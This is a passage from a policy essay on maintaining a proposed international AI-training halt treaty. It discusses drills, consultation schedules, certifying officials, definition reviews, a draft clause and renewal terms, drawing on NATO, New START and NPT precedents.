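Test declarations would check whether messages arrive and whether anyone reads them. They must be impossible to confuse with real ones. In January 2018 an employee in Hawaii sent a live missile alert to the public during a drill, and the state took 38 minutes to correct it. A false halt notice could interrupt a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars or, worse, lead companies to wait for confirmation before acting on later notices. Each test should begin with an agreed code, and company systems should be unable to act on a message that carries it.

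Frequent use can also weaken a clause. Article 4 of NATO's treaty lets any ally call emergency consultations, and Poland and Estonia both did in 2025 after violations of their airspace. NATO officials have since asked members to use it sparingly in case it loses its meaning, according to Kommersant's *Rapporteur* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of another outlet's reporting. A halt treaty could avoid this by scheduling consultations at fixed intervals, such as every three months. A government could then raise a worrying test result without appearing to declare a crisis.

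Each party should name the official who will certify a finding, along with two deputies, and update the names whenever any of the three leaves. It should also file in advance a list of everyone the official must consult. In 2001, NATO's ambassadors discovered such requirements on the night they needed to decide, although a day's delay did no harm then.

Definitions also need to be reviewed every year. NATO's officials had to decide in one evening how words from 1949 applied to hijacked airliners. At the current pace of AI progress, a trigger could become meaningless much faster. The technical body could check whether the trigger would have covered each of the year's worst incidents and near misses, and publish the answers. Companies and courts would then have worked examples, and the council would learn where the wording fails before it has to rely on it.

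A clause covering the main duties might read:

> Once a year the Council shall rehearse a finding under Annex A with simulated evidence, and each Party shall return its decision within 72 hours. The Secretariat shall report to all Parties how long each Party took. If an exercise is postponed, the Council shall hold it within 60 days. Each Party shall keep the names of its certifying official and two deputies on file with the Secretariat. A decision not to act on a given occasion shall not change the meaning or force of Article [halt].

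The second sentence will be unpopular, because a government that misses the deadline in an exercise would reveal that it might miss a real one, and its rivals could then lose confidence in the treaty. But they would otherwise be relying on a promise the government could not keep, and a slow response can be fixed while the halt is still dormant.

Renewal votes are the riskiest form of upkeep. They would make every new legislature decide whether it still wanted the treaty, which is a real benefit for a duty this large, but they would also create dates on which the duty could lapse. The United States and Russia extended New START in February 2021, two days before it expired. The approaching deadline over Iran pushed three governments to act, but it also influenced when they acted.

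The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a better model. It had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely while keeping a review conference every five years. Some countries without nuclear weapons later regretted giving up the leverage of an expiry date. A halt treaty could likewise continue by default, with the same two-yearly review as the halt statute. If legislators insist on an expiry date, the text could postpone it by a year whenever the early indicator has been met, so that the treaty could not expire while inspectors were counting chips.
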